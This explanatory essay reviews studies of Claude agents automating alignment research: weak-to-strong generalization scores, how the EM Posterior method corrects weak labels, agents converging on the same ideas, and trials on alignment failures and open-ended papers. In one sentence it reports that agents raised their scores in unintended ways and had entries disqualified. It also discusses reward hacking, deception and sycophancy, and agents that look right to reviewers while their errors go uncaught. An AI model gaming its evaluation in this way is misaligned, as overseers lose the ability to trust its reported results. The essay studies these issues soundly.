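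Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, the researchers' baseline code, and a shared forum and code store. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents planned their own work. In earlier, smaller trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made results worse because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested an idea with less compute.

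### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods: plain training on the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing out the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours in total. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That total is about 16 times the computing bill estimated earlier for a variant paper with five methods.

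The human result is a weak benchmark for the agents. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing methods by test score. PGR is noisy, so the best of many scores will tend to be too high. This selection is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it means 0.97 may overstate how well the method would do on new questions.

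Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods.

| Method | What it changes | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Looks for a "better reply" signal in the student's activations, then adjusts the student until its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimates which weak labels are correct | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
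| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on examples from which the student learned least | 0.62 |

All five keep the same models, data and score but change how the student learns or answers, as variant papers do. Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien" and give Overlap Density as their example, but Shin and colleagues had already proposed a related idea, that weak-to-strong generalization depends on examples where an easy pattern and a hard one overlap.

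The method that scored 0.93 also averages the answers of 16 trained students. An average of several models usually beats a single model, even when all learned from correct labels. If the strong ceiling was measured with one model, part of the recovered gap may come from averaging rather than from better use of weak labels.

EleutherAI had little success with similar techniques, possibly because it tested them on yes-or-no tasks where plain training had left little to improve. Plain training leaves most of the performance gap open on chat preferences, so a better method could help more there.

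### How one method corrects the weak labels

The EM Posterior method combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a technique that alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the correct labels) and refitting a model to those estimates.

The first step is to ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. Three prompts and two orders, for example, give six answers. Their average is the student's preference, and their spread indicates how stable that preference is.

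The method then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. The error rate can depend on the supervisor's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's predictions, and whether the two models agree. Because the method has no correct labels to learn from, it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

Bayes' rule combines the two sources:

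$$\Pr(y \mid w) \propto \Pr(w \mid y)\,\Pr(y)$$

Here $y$ is the reply that is actually better and $w$ is the supervisor's choice. $\Pr(y)$ comes from the student's prediction and $\Pr(w \mid y)$ from the estimated error rates.

Suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. On examples like this one, the supervisor picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The chance that A is better is then

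$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

and the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor were more reliable and picked B only 10% of the time when A is better and 90% of the time when B is better, the chance would be 0.21 and the supervisor's label would stand.

The method softens the uncertain probabilities and trains the student on the results. It then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the error rates, updates the labels and repeats the training. After two rounds, the student answers the test questions by itself.

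This method works only if the untrained student already makes useful predictions. It probably does for chat replies, because of pretraining leakage. On a task that no person has done, the method might have little information with which to correct the supervisor's mistakes.

### Agents that settled on the same ideas

Each of the nine agents started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without suggestions. The agents without suggestions quickly settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

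To measure the narrowing, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents at each point:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents working on nine different families would have an entropy of 3.2 bits. If seven of them moved to self-training and the other two stayed on separate families, it would fall to 1.0 bit. Entropy collapsed quickly among the agents without suggestions, while different starting points prevented the collapse.

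These agents had no thesis deadline, reviewers or grant applications, so career incentives can't explain why they converged. Self-training may have been the obvious thing to try. Some of the similarity among variant papers written by people could have the same cause, since people with the same training often think of the same methods. But the comparison with people is loose, because nine copies of one model are more alike than nine research groups. Wen and colleagues also ran only one team of agents in each condition.

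### Other tasks and a production model

To see whether the agents' ideas worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two leading methods from the chat task to judging whether maths solutions are correct and whether computer code is correct. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings but not to change the method.

The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about double the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

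The production test applied the EM Posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. If the student in the example above had given A a 50% chance instead of 70%, Bayes' rule would have put A at 40%, and the student would have been trained on the supervisor's label.

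Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's opinions badly, since they asked only for a one-letter answer and never let it reason first. The test also didn't use the agents' best method. It used EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97, so the best method might have done better on Sonnet 4. Anthropic nevertheless describes EM Posterior as the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, which emphasises the failed transfer, also calls it the winning method.

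The agents also raised their scores in ways that the researchers had neither intended nor predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

### Ten alignment failures in August

Anthropic's next study had no weak supervisor but still used a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten unwanted behaviours in small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

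The score has the same form as PGR, but its floor is the untrained model's result and its ceiling is a perfect score. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The best method for each behaviour closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success). For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the method they produced did not generalise. A method developed on one dataset in a weak-to-strong paper could also fail to generalise.

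To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each proposal. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

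Different starting points had helped the agents in April, but specific human proposals made no difference in August. The agents also improved while exploring few ideas, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Perhaps the literature already contained a good technique for these behaviours, whereas the known methods for the weak-to-strong chat task had stalled at a PGR of 0.23.

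In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising the same automated audit that produced these figures, which favours its result. Still, working directly on the large model may avoid some of the problems Wen and colleagues had when they transferred a method from a small one.

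Chen and colleagues later narrowed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In that version, they claim only that the methods "largely" preserve a model's general abilities.

### Questions without a score

Much research has no score for an agent to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed. For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the result.

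The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

The agents did badly once those ideas ran into problems. They tested the ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave them up quickly and settled for negative results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after 5. The tables agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Automated reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

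Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also failed to run large enough experiments or make a new contribution. Unlike the earlier agent, it spent money too fast, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI is not imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with stronger models.

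The weaknesses they describe would be especially harmful in a disanalogy test. To test for imitation saliency, a researcher has to decide what evidence would settle the question and recognise when an experiment is too small to detect the effect. If an agent ran a weak test, found no difference and concluded that imitation saliency doesn't matter, it would give false reassurance.

### What changes for academic groups

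Variants are now cheap to produce. Anthropic spent about $2,000 per agent, while a student's time on a median-length project costs about $25,000 at OpenAI's fellowship rate. Wen and colleagues released their environment, datasets and baselines, so other groups can run the same search. On the chat data, PGR has already reached 0.97, so a new method can add very little.

Faster engineering could strengthen the incentive to write variants. In the earlier papers-per-year model, if agents saved three months on every project, a variant would take one month instead of four, and a disanalogy test six months instead of nine. A student could then expect 4.2 accepted variants or 0.7 accepted tests a year, and the ratio would rise from 2.25 to 6. If agents shortened both kinds of project by the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same. Reviewers might also lose interest in methods that anyone can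 generate for a few thousand dollars, which would make variants less attractive.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Building their own environment took considerable effort. In the coding task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from difficulty alone. Their tests on unfamiliar questions still missed some methods that relied on quirks of the data, so they recommend checking agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

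A disanalogy test is largely an evaluation of this kind, and academic groups could build more of them. A group might use labels from hurried people or a password-locked student, then have agents search for training methods that still work under those conditions. The researchers would decide which feature of human oversight to add, and the agents would write the variants.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less confident that people can do their part well. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they give PGR as an example of a measure that people invented and agents now optimise. Someone still has to judge what a high PGR implies about aligning a superhuman model. That judgement has no clear test, and experts may get it wrong systematically. They also expect errors in agents' research to be harder to catch than human errors, because training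 rewards agents for work that looks right to people, reviewers have less time for each result as results multiply, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

They also warn that a large body of research can look stronger than it is when the studies share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being misleading. If the reasons are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Weak-to-strong variants all assume that a small model's errors are similar enough to a person's. Having agents produce more variants doesn't make this assumption more likely to be true.

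Bowkis and colleagues argue mostly from general principles and do not measure how often such errors occur. They acknowledge that their concern also applies to papers by people. Wen and colleagues report that they could still understand the agents' methods and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they were checking whether a method raised PGR for sound reasons, which is easier than checking whether PGR measures the right thing.
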